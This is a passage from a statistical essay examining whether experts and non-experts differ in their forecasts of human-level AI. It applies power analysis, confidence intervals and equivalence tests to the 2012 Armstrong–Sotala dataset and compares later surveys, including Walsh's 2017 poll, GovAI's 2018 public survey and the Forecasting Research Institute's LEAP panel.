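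The reader was right about chance but wrong to suggest that Armstrong could therefore put his case "even a bit more strongly". If a sample is so small that luck could have produced the visible differences, luck could also have hidden a real one. Armstrong's caution was a good reason to make no claim either way, but a few months later the 2012 paper called the groups indistinguishable.

### What a significance test asks

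The reader also remarked that people can see a difference between two charts but not how often luck would produce one as large. A significance test measures how often. We could write each of the 95 predictions on a card, shuffle the cards, and deal 62 into one pile and 33 into another. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years away, and we would compare the proportion of those cards in each pile. Because the deal is random, any gap between the piles is due to luck. The p-value is the fraction of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if that fraction is below 5%.

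The real gap was 5.5 points, with 34% of "experts" against 39% of "non-experts". About two in three shuffles give a gap at least that large, so the p-value is about 0.66. Three of the 62 "experts" and four of the 33 "non-experts" gave dates beyond 2100, and the p-value for that difference is about 0.23. The reader's forecast was therefore correct for both figures the 2012 paper gives for the two groups.

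A small sample can still produce a significant result if the difference is extreme. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives an example from the edited dataset, where all six predictions made before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, the probability that all six would be is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%.

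But a p-value accounts only for chance in sampling, and those six people probably weren't typical of their time. The same page describes an early survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie, in which 63 respondents gave a median wait of fifty years, longer than in most modern surveys. The fifty is rough, because the survey apparently offered no option between twenty and fifty years. Armstrong was worried about this kind of bias from unrepresentative samples. It is a fair reason to distrust a significant result, but it doesn't make a non-significant result any more informative.

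### How large a gap the 2012 data could detect

A confidence interval is more useful here than a p-value, because it gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample, is:

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 62 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 33) ≈ 0.104, or 10.4 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed 5.5-point difference, from about −15 to +26 points. The data are therefore consistent with non-experts favouring the 16-to-25-year window by 26 points, or with experts favouring it by 15. Few people would call the groups "almost identical" if either difference were real.

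The other way to see the problem is to work out the test's power, the chance that it detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists. The smallest detectable difference is the gap that the test would find 80% of the time:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *p* is the share of all predictions in the window (0.36), and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. The 2.8 is the sum of two numbers. An observed gap has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for four samples in five to clear the bar. With groups of 62 and 33, the answer is 29 points. Smaller gaps would usually go unnoticed:

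| True gap | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 8% |
| 10 points | 16% |
| 20 points | 49% |
| 29 points | 80% |
| 40 points | 97% |

A null result is therefore decent evidence against a very large gap but almost no evidence against a modest one. Suppose someone initially thinks the true gap is equally likely to be zero or 10 points. The test gives a null result 95% of the time if the gap is zero and 84% of the time if it is 10 points, so a null result should raise their confidence in "no gap" from 50% to only 53% (95 / (95 + 84)). If the alternative were a 40-point gap, the same result would raise it to 97%. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* says that the similarity of expert and lay predictions, even if real, would be weak evidence against expertise. For gaps of around 10 points, "weak" may overstate the strength of that evidence.

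The same calculation works for average dates. The smallest detectable difference between two averages is 2.8 × √(1/62 + 1/33), or about 0.6 standard deviations. The 2014 paper reported standard deviations of 26 and 27 years, so the smallest detectable difference is about 16 years. If experts expected AI ten years earlier than non-experts, a difference that would matter to most people planning around AI, the test would miss it more often than not.

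These figures don't account for errors in labelling people as experts or non-experts. If those errors shrank the gap between the groups to about 0.74 of its true size, actual experts and non-experts would have to differ by about 39 points, or 21 years, for the difference to be detectable in the mislabelled groups.

### Comparing the whole curves

Comparing the share of predictions in one ten-year window leaves out most of the data, while a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses all of it. Each group has a curve showing the share of its predictions that put AI within one year, within two years, and so on, up to 100%. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the two curves. For example, if 60% of experts and 40% of non-experts expect AI within thirty years, the gap at thirty years is 20 percentage points.

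Because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap at any point, a big gap is more likely to arise by chance, and the threshold for significance is higher. The usual approximation for the 5% threshold is 1.36 × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), which is 29 points for groups of 62 and 33. This matches the earlier figure only by coincidence. In the earlier test, an observed gap of about 20 points is significant, and a true gap of 29 points gives an 80% chance of a significant result. In the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the observed gap itself has to reach 29 points, so the true gap would have to be somewhat larger to be found reliably.

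Comparing bar charts by eye, as Armstrong and Sotala did, is probably worse at detecting a difference than either test. A 29-point gap between the curves might build up over five neighbouring bars, at about six points a bar, which is two predictions in a group of 33. A difference of two predictions is easy to miss in any one bar, but over five bars it could add up to a large difference in what the groups expect.

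People can also see patterns in a plot that are only chance. One reader of Armstrong's August post stretched the scatter plot and saw four or five clusters, which might each reflect a different theory of when AI would come. Another replied that clusters in so few data points would probably not reappear in new data. A third reader assessed the bump at 50 years using the rule that a count of *N* typically varies by about √*N*. Under this rule, a bar of nine predictions could easily have been six or twelve.

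Two other comparisons of these predictions also found that groups looked alike. AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000, and the 2012 paper compared 15 failed predictions with the rest. Both have even less power than the comparison of experts with non-experts:

| Comparison | Group sizes | Largest gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts" and "non-experts" in the 2012 dataset | 62 and 33 | 29 points |
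| Predictions since 2000 and before 2000 | 41 and 18 | 38 points |
| Failed predictions and all others | 15 and 80 | 38 points |

For the predictions before and after 2000, AI Impacts found that the largest gap was about 15 points and judged it "fairly likely by chance", citing unpublished calculations. With groups of these sizes, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than 90% of the time. The observed curves are very similar, but a true gap of 20 or 25 points could easily have produced them.

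As AI Impacts also pointed out, the failed predictions should have looked different from the rest. Failed predictions tend to be short ones, even if people's prediction habits don't change. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person says AI is 10 years away, another says 20 and a third says 30. By 2011, all three predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. The failures are three 10-year predictions, two 20-year predictions and one 30-year prediction, although people made equal numbers of each. AI Impacts inferred from the matching charts that earlier predictors must have had different habits from later ones. That follows if the match is real, but with only 15 failures, the charts could match by chance.

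### Whether experts agree more closely

The claim that experts agree with each other no more closely than non-experts do needs its own test, because a test of averages can miss a large difference in the spread of predictions.

The usual method compares the two standard deviations as a ratio. If the dates followed a bell curve, the logarithm of that ratio would have a standard error of about √(1/(2 × 61) + 1/(2 × 32)), or 0.154. For the test to find a difference 80% of the time, the logarithm would have to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, or 0.43. Since *e*^−0.43 is 0.65, the experts' standard deviation would have to be about 35% smaller than the non-experts'. If the non-experts' figure is 27 years, the experts' would have to be below 18.

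The 2014 paper's figures of 26 and 27 years are much closer together than that. But the 95% interval for their ratio runs from expert predictions being about 30% less spread out than non-expert ones to about 30% more. The data therefore can't rule out that expert predictions are really a quarter less spread out, which would mean that experts agree with each other appreciably more than non-experts do.

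The predicted dates don't follow a bell curve, which makes a difference between the groups even harder to detect. Most predictors expect AI within a few decades, but a few expect it centuries away, and those few greatly increase the spread. In the edited dataset, AI Impacts found a mean date of 2067, thirty years after the median, and called the mean "fairly meaningless". The standard deviation is even more sensitive to extreme dates because it squares each date's distance from the mean.

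Armstrong's own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207 shows how much one record can change the spread. Adding it to 32 non-expert dates with an average of 2040 and a standard deviation of 27 years raises the standard deviation to 39 years. That increase of almost half is nearly a large enough difference for the test to detect.

If waiting times follow an exponential distribution, with many short waits and a few long ones, the standard error roughly doubles, and the experts' spread would have to be nearly 60% narrower to be detectable. The ordinary test, which assumes a bell curve, would also find a difference that isn't there about a third of the time instead of 5%. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, as the 2014 paper did, makes the figures more stable but understates the spread. A better approach would compare the range covered by the middle half of each group, or use the logarithms of the waiting times,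 and get the p-value by shuffling the expert and non-expert labels, though it would still be limited to 95 predictions.

### The groups sorted by occupation

Sorting people by occupation corrects the labels but leaves fewer records. In Armstrong's redone chart, 37% of the 35 researchers and 35% of the 23 non-researchers expected AI in 10 to 25 years. With groups of that size, the smallest detectable difference is 36 percentage points, only slightly below the 39 points for the mislabelled groups, so the near-identical percentages are no better evidence of similarity than the original finding.

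Small samples also make it hard to tell whether the apparent difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is real. Since 2000, AGI researchers have made 13 predictions and other AI researchers 16, so a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs a gap of about 51 percentage points to show a significant difference. At 2051, the other AI researchers' median date, the gap is only about 35 points (presumably 11 of 13 against 8 of 16), and randomly shuffling the group labels gives a gap this large about 11% of the time.

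The difference between the groups' medians is not significant on this evidence, although the larger 2018 conference survey found a similar difference. Anyone who tested only the edited dataset and took a null result to mean there was no difference would have wrongly concluded that AGI researchers and other AI researchers think alike.

The most striking contrast between AI Impacts' groups is in the most distant predictions. Of the 35 researchers, 6 (17%) put AI more than 75 years away, compared with 4 of the 8 "others" (50%). The p-value for this difference is about 0.07. If one of those four "others" had predicted AI within 75 years, the contrast would be much weaker.

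Even a p-value of 0.07 overstates the evidence, because it is calculated as if this were the only comparison anyone would have made. There are at least five reasonable ways to merge the four groups and two bands of waiting times to compare, which gives at least ten possible tests. In ten independent tests of groups that don't differ, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.07 or lower is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. These comparisons overlap, so the real chance is lower, but picking out the largest gap after seeing the table is still a poor way to find a real difference. The contrast is worth testing on new data, where an analyst could specify it in advance.

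### How much data would have been enough

Halving the smallest difference a study can reliably detect takes four times as many people. A study needs about 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a 10-point gap, such as 34% against 44%. It needs about 1,200 in each group to have the same chance of finding a 5.5-point gap like the one in the 2012 paper.

The 2012 dataset falls far short of this. Its groups of 62 and 33 give about the same precision as two groups of 43, because the smaller group limits the comparison. Adding more experts would have helped little, since a comparison with only 33 non-experts could not have revealed gaps much smaller than 23 points, even with an unlimited number of experts. Wang and Potter found only 95 dated predictions from more than sixty years of public statements, so a search for several hundred more was unlikely to succeed, and asking people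 directly was the realistic way to get enough data.

### Testing for similarity

Someone who wants to show that two groups are alike needs an equivalence test. An ordinary test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no gap, while an equivalence test checks whether they contradict the assumption that the gap is at least as large as some margin. With too little data, neither assumption can be rejected, so the ordinary test finds no difference, but the equivalence test doesn't support calling the groups alike.

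The researcher has to set the margin before looking at the data, since otherwise it is easy to choose one that the data satisfy. The margin should be the largest gap that would make no practical difference. For the share of people who expect AI in 16 to 25 years, 10 percentage points seems reasonable, though others might defend 5 or 15.

In the standard version of the test, the groups pass if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the test checks each direction separately at the 5% level. The interval for the 2012 figures runs from about −12 to +23 points, so the groups fail with a margin of 10, 15 or 20 points. They would pass only with a margin of 23 points or more, which would mean treating 34% and 56% as much the same.

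No result could have passed the 10-point test with groups of this size. Even if the two percentages had been equal, the interval would have extended 17 points in each direction. If the experts' and non-experts' average dates had been identical, the true averages could still have been about nine years apart. A study needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that two groups with no real gap are within 10 points of each other.

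Calling the groups "indistinguishable" was accurate in the narrow sense that the data could not distinguish them. But the same data would also have failed to show a 20-point difference between the groups about half the time.

### Repeated speakers and copied dates

All these calculations assume that each prediction is independent of the others. If one person appears three times with nearly the same date, the second and third records add very little information. A standard approximation for the number of independent predictions that a dataset is worth is:

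effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of records, *m* is the average number of records per person, and *r* is the correlation between one person's predictions. If people never change their minds, *r* is 1 and each person counts as one observation, but if each person's predictions are unrelated to one another, *r* is 0 and every record counts as one.

In *AI timeline predictions*, Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law using one prediction per person, which cut 66 records to 46. If the whole dataset shrank at the same rate, the 95 predictions would count as about 66 independent ones, roughly 43 from "experts" and 23 from "non-experts". The smallest detectable difference in the share of predictions would rise from 29 percentage points to 35. This is the worst case, because it assumes a person's repeat predictions add no information, and some people do revise their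 dates over the decades.

Copying between people has a similar effect but is harder to measure. In the November 2012 discussion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, one participant compared AI predictors to that year's US election forecasters. Those forecasters all read each other's blogs, but someone who saw only their predictions would have thought they had reached similar numbers independently. If AI predictors came in groups of five who read the same things, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the formula (with *m* as the group size) would make the 95 predictions equivalent to about 32 independent ones.

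If non-experts copy experts, the gap between the groups shrinks. Suppose half of the non-experts take their dates from experts and the other half differ from the experts by 20 points. The groups as a whole then differ by 10 points, and the chance of detecting a difference falls from 49% to 16%.

A reader suggested this kind of copying to Armstrong in August 2012, and he thought it unlikely. He argued that copying would give non-experts the same predicted dates as experts, but not the same waiting times. That is true if the copying happens decades later, as when someone in 2010 repeats a 1990 prediction of 2030. But a journalist who interviews a researcher and reports the date that year copies both the date and the wait. Armstrong's better reason was that most of the non-experts he had read seemed to give a date on their own authority, sometimes with a mention of Moore's law. That is some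 evidence against direct copying, though people who absorbed a date from experts may not remember its source.

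## Asking experts and outsiders the same question

A survey avoids most of the problems of collecting published predictions. Everyone answers within a few weeks, so "twenty years away" means the same date for all of them. The researcher decides who is an expert before seeing any dates, and each person counts once. People who have never published a prediction can take part, and so can people who think human-level AI will never come, whom the 2012 dataset left out. Surveys can also be much larger. Toby Walsh's 2017 poll had 301 experts and 548 non-experts, which is enough to detect a difference of about 10 percentage points in the share of each group that names a given period, down from 29.

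Surveys can't fully control who replies, though, and people who do may be more interested in AI, or more excited about it, than people who ignore the invitation. The answers may also depend on how the question defines human-level AI. This matters less within a single survey, where everyone sees the same definition, than when someone compares outsiders from one survey with experts from another.

### Walsh's poll of 2017

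Walsh recruited 200 authors from two selective AI conferences and 101 robotics experts, who had either published at a leading robotics conference or were Fellows of a professional robotics society. The non-experts were 548 readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes news and opinion from academics. They had followed a link in an article about Libratus, a program that had just beaten some of the world's top poker players.

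Everyone estimated when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a computer could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* gives these medians:

| Chance of human-level AI | AI experts | Robotics experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

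The two expert groups gave similar dates, and the non-experts expected a 50% chance more than twenty years sooner than either. These dates are approximate because respondents had to choose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and Walsh interpolated between the two nearest dates. We know only that the median expert fell between 2050 and 2075 and the median non-expert between 2030 and 2040, which still puts them at least ten years apart. The experts' dates for a 90% chance, 2109 and 2118, are less reliable because they depend on how "after 2100" is interpreted.

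The respondents' other answers fit their dates. Before they reached the question about human-level AI, they went through 70 occupations and marked the ones that machines were likely to take over within two decades. Non-experts marked 36.5 on average, AI experts 31.1 and robotics experts 29.0. The gap between the non-experts and each expert group was far too large to put down to chance (p < 0.0001). People who gave later dates for human-level AI also tended to mark fewer occupations, so the dates seem to reflect a general view of how fast the technology is moving. (The occupation averages cover only 473 of the 548 non-experts, for reasons that are unclear, according to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*.)

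The non-experts are the weak point of the comparison. They were hardly typical of the public, since 85% had a degree and 40% reported an income of $100,000 or more. They had also just read an article that reported a victory for AI and discussed a well-known study of automation by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne. Frey and Osborne had labelled 37 of the same 70 occupations as at risk, and the median non-expert also marked 37. This could be a coincidence, but the article may well have made its readers expect faster progress.

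The result also depends on which experts are chosen. Walsh took the question from Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the median date for a 50% chance was 2040 across all 170 respondents, one year later than the date Walsh's non-experts gave. If Walsh had compared his non-experts with those respondents, the 50% dates would have looked almost identical, much as expert and non-expert predictions did to Armstrong and Sotala.

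### The American public in 2018

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the chapter of their report that covers these answers, defines the term as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. (GovAI is a research centre that studies AI policy.)

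The median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. To get a single date, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, as Grace and colleagues had done for a 2016 survey of AI researchers. The average curve reached 50% in 2026 for the public and in 2061 for the researchers.

The 35-year gap is large, but the two surveys were two years apart and asked different questions. The researchers' definition was stricter because it required machines to be better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained the result, because the gap was too large and because they had found similar answers in a 2017 pilot that, they said, used the researchers' definition. The pilot is weak support, because the wording that GovAI reproduces from it requires only systems that can complete tasks as well as the average human,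 which is no stricter than the main survey's definition.

Walsh's poll is better evidence. Its AI experts predicted when AI would match a typical human in most professions, which is an easier target, and their median date was also 2061. The two samples of researchers differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a looser definition would not have brought the researchers' date close to 2026.

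A more serious worry is that people often say "50%" when they have no idea. The earliest date in the GovAI survey was ten years away, so anyone who answered this way ended up predicting human-level AI by 2028. All 2,000 respondents gave a percentage for every date, although 18% said they didn't know whether such machines would be good or bad for humanity. Some of them probably had no view about dates either. If the earliest date had been twenty years away, the public's predicted date might have been much later.

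A technical education made little difference. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median chance of 50% by 2028 and 70% by 2038, close to everyone else's. They were less confident about 2068, at 73% compared with 88% for the others. If expertise made the researchers more cautious, it must be something more specific than knowing how computers work.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

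The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute asks the same people five or six questions roughly every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe how they chose three groups.

They sought experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy organisations, and let invitees recommend others. By late 2025, 339 experts had completed at least one survey, and the largest group was the 119 policy researchers. This definition of an expert is much broader than Walsh's.

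The 60 superforecasters had excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, mostly from a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The public group had 1,400 Americans, most of whom had taken part in the institute's earlier research and shown unusual commitment to it. Murphy and colleagues weighted the public group's answers to match the US population by age, education, party and other traits.

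Everyone on the panel sees background information and past figures before answering, and accurate forecasts can win prizes. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median superforecaster 90. The public participants are therefore more like attentive amateurs than a random sample of voters.

The experts who took part also differed somewhat from those invited. About 4,000 people were on the institute's lists, not counting those whom other experts recommended, and 280 of them took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. The share who worked at the top AI companies fell from 18% to 8%. The results barely changed when Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for both imbalances, but weighting cannot correct for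 traits that nobody measured, such as enthusiasm for AI.

In the first three surveys, in 2025, the experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. For the top AI score in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median predictions were 75% for experts and 50% for the public. The groups still overlapped a lot. A randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress.

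Computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers gave much the same answers as one another. The panel doesn't separate AGI researchers from other AI researchers, so this agreement is not evidence against the gap between those two groups in older data.

### The panel's dates for AGI

The panel asked about AGI in its eighth survey, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as a human doing the same work. A footnote in the post describes a stronger system, one that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

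The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group gave an 80% chance. An expert with the median answers would therefore give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts' conditional dates were 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance, so 62.5% falls halfway between them, at about 2057. That later date is the right one for comparing the panel with Walsh's experts, because they could answer "never".

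The post gives no AGI date for the public. The institute's next two surveys, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered other subjects, so the spring dates were still current in July 2026.

The closest thing to a timeline prediction from all three groups concerns software. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can do, counted in the hours a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how far this would rise by the end of 2026, and when it would reach eight hours:

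| Group | Longest task by end of 2026 | Year for eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The groups nearly agreed about 2026 but were up to nine years apart on the eight-hour mark. Their answers for 2026 imply that the length doubles every seven or eight months, and at that pace it would reach eight hours before the end of 2027 for all three groups. The public's date is ten years later. Even if the length grew by the same number of hours each month, it would reach eight hours in 2029 based on the public's figure for 2026. Either most members of the public expect progress to almost stop, or they answered the two questions without connecting them.

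### The question that people misread

The panel's own researchers misdescribed the question behind one of its most quoted results. The first survey set out slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, but the question had asked what percentage of the panel's members would choose that scenario at the end of 2030.

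In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal uses an example to show why the difference matters. In a slightly adapted version, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected vote is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. That is the best answer under the panel's scoring, which penalises the squared error. If the panel penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. The same belief could therefore appear in the results as 36%, as 20%, or as 23% if the expert misread the question.

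Nobody knows how many people misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages, but at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. After titotal and another forum member, Yarrow Bouchard, raised the problem, the researchers corrected their report's wording but could not change the answers.

They asked about votes because in 2030 they can count the votes and score the forecasts, whereas people may still be arguing about whether progress was rapid. They also told titotal that the error had little effect on their main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. This seems right, since the gap between experts and the public also appears on simple questions such as the one about work hours.

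The mistake resembles the one in 2012, when figures about how people argued were treated as figures about who they were. It also affects how we should read the AGI dates, because the panel asked when most of its members would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the panel will take five years to accept it should answer 2050.

### Why the order reversed

In 2017 and 2018, outsiders gave much earlier dates than experts. In 2025 and 2026, members of the public on the panel expected slower progress than its experts did. This doesn't necessarily mean that the two groups changed places as AI improved.

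AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved fourteen years earlier between 2016 and 2023, to 2047, a date 80,000 Hours also cites. That was still later than the outsiders' dates of 2039 and 2026. For the experts to predict an earlier date than the public, the public would also have had to move its own date many years later, just as chatbots were becoming famous.

Other polls suggest that ordinary Americans, when asked directly about human-level AI, still give earlier dates than experts do. The Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that in 2023 the median US adult expected sentient AI in only five years, sooner than in 2021. Sentience is different from ability, but the polling firm Public First asked about human-level intelligence and found that 55% of Americans expected it by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% a year earlier.

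Much of the reversal therefore probably comes from the questions. A person can believe that computers will soon be as clever as people, in some loose sense, and still doubt that AI will help with a fifth of all work by 2030. The panel's questions are mostly about measurable things like work hours and test scores, and they come with current figures, which may make big changes seem less likely. Asking the panel's public for an AGI date would be a good test of this explanation. If it is right, they should give an early date, even though they gave a late one for eight-hour software tasks.

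However, Walsh's poll counts against it. Its 70 occupations were also fairly specific, yet the non-experts expected more change than the experts did. This could be because the non-experts had just read about the poker program, or because experts really have become more optimistic than the public about specific tasks since 2017. The available surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

The gap between experts and the public within the panel is harder to dismiss, because everyone got the same questions and background information. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause, since Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in earlier studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected faster progress than the other.

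The gap between experts and the public also grew over time. In the first and eighth surveys, nine months apart, the panel rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose most, from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered the same question, this change at least is real. It was probably also in the right direction, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has recently moved faster than all three groups expected.

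None of these outsiders closely resembles the non-experts of 2012, who were interested enough in AI to publish a timeline prediction. A survey that asked researchers and non-experts of that kind the same question would be a much closer test of the original claim.

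## Scoring predictions against what happened

Two groups can give exactly the same set of dates and still differ completely in how often they are right. Suppose four inventions arrive in 2010, 2020, 2030 and 2040, and four engineers and four journalists each predict one of them:

| Invention | Arrives | Engineer's prediction | Journalist's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 2010 | 2040 |
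| B | 2020 | 2020 | 2030 |
| C | 2030 | 2030 | 2020 |
| D | 2040 | 2040 | 2010 |

Each group names each year once, so their predictions have the same median and spread and look identical on a chart. Yet every engineer is right, while the journalists are off by 20 years on average. More predictions of this kind would not reveal the difference, because the groups differ only in which date they give each invention.

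Because human-level AI is a single event, two groups that predicted the same spread of calendar dates for it would also have the same spread of errors, whenever it arrived. But the closest match Armstrong and Sotala found was between waiting times, which doesn't guarantee similar errors because the predictions they studied were made over six decades. A prediction of "twenty years" was wrong if made in 1965 but may turn out to be right if made in 2010.

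The same problem affects Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert predictions with 15 predictions that had already failed. Most of the failures dated from before the "AI winter", a slump in AI research in the 1980s and 1990s. The predicted waiting times looked alike in both groups, so they thought that recent predictions might well suffer from the same biases and errors. But recent predictions could share the biases and still be correct, because people who always say that AI is twenty years away will be right twenty years before it arrives.

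### Why only early dates could fail

In 2012, those 15 failures were the only predictions in the dataset that could be scored, because the other 80 gave dates still in the future. Until human-level AI exists, the only error anyone can confirm is a date that was too early, so a count of failures can include only people who gave early dates.

Suppose that in 1970 an optimist predicts human-level AI by 2000 and a pessimist predicts it by 2300. By 2012, only the optimist's prediction has failed. But if human-level AI then arrives in 2035, the optimist was off by 35 years and the pessimist by 265.

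Statisticians call such data censored, meaning they know only a limit on some of the values. In 2012, a prediction that AI would arrive in 2000 had an error of at least 12 years, while the error of a prediction of 2030 could have been anything from zero upwards. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends with some patients still alive, but they can still estimate survival times because other patients have died. Timeline predictions all concern the same event, which has not happened yet, so there are no completed cases to learn from.

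Counting failures in the edited dataset would be misleading. The seven predictions that AI researchers made before 2000 had a median date of 1988, so at least four had failed by 2012. The eight early futurist predictions had a median of about 2031, so at least four had not failed by then. The futurists would look better on this count, but mostly because they made their predictions later, and nobody in 2012 knew whether 2031 was a good guess.

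The median of Armstrong's dates for the 95 predictions was 2030, so by the end of that year at least half of them can be checked against what happened.

### Who would win for a given arrival date

Nobody can score the remaining dates yet, but the table below shows how many years off each group's median prediction would be if human-level AI arrived in a given year. The medians are for predictions since 2000, using AI Impacts' sorting by occupation, with 2031 for the futurists.

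| Group and median | AI arrives in 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers (2033) | 3 too late | 7 too early | 17 too early | 47 too early |
| Other AI researchers (2051) | 21 too late | 11 too late | 1 too late | 29 too early |
| Futurists (2031) | 1 too late | 9 too early | 19 too early | 49 too early |
| Others (2101) | 71 too late | 61 too late | 51 too late | 21 too late |

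The group whose median is closer to the actual date scores better, so the lead changes halfway between two groups' medians. AGI researchers beat other AI researchers only if human-level AI arrives before 2042. The "others" beat AI researchers outside AGI only if it arrives after 2076. That second date is uncertain because AI Impacts elsewhere gave the "others" a median of 2062, which would move it about twenty years earlier.

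The 2042 date is also approximate, because the years AI Impacts recorded tend to be too late. If both groups of researchers expected AI five years earlier than recorded, the lead would change in 2037.

A group's median prediction can be accurate even when its members' predictions aren't. If half of a group predicted 2020 and the other half predicted 2060, the median would be 2040. If AI arrived in 2040, the median would be exactly right, but every member would be off by twenty years.

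Forecasters in 2026 disagree about which column of the table is most likely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They changed their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. An automated AI researcher is a narrower target than human-level AI, but its arrival in 2027 would make the 2030 column, where futurists and AGI researchers do best, much more plausible.

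The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), by contrast, gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. If that is right, AI researchers outside the AGI field made the most accurate predictions. Anyone who judges the old forecasts by a current one therefore has to decide first whose current forecast to trust, which is the original problem.

### The persuasion tournament

Armstrong and Sotala suggested a partial solution. Some predictors, such as Kurzweil, also predict steps on the way to AI, and people can check those predictions much sooner. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the largest set of such checks comparing experts, skilled forecasters and the public.

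The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament between June and October 2022, with 169 participants. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports two groups, of 80 and 89 people. One group consisted of superforecasters and the other of experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions with others in their own group. The organisers later merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, who debated and forecast again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy.

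By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations in accuracy, which was not statistically significant.

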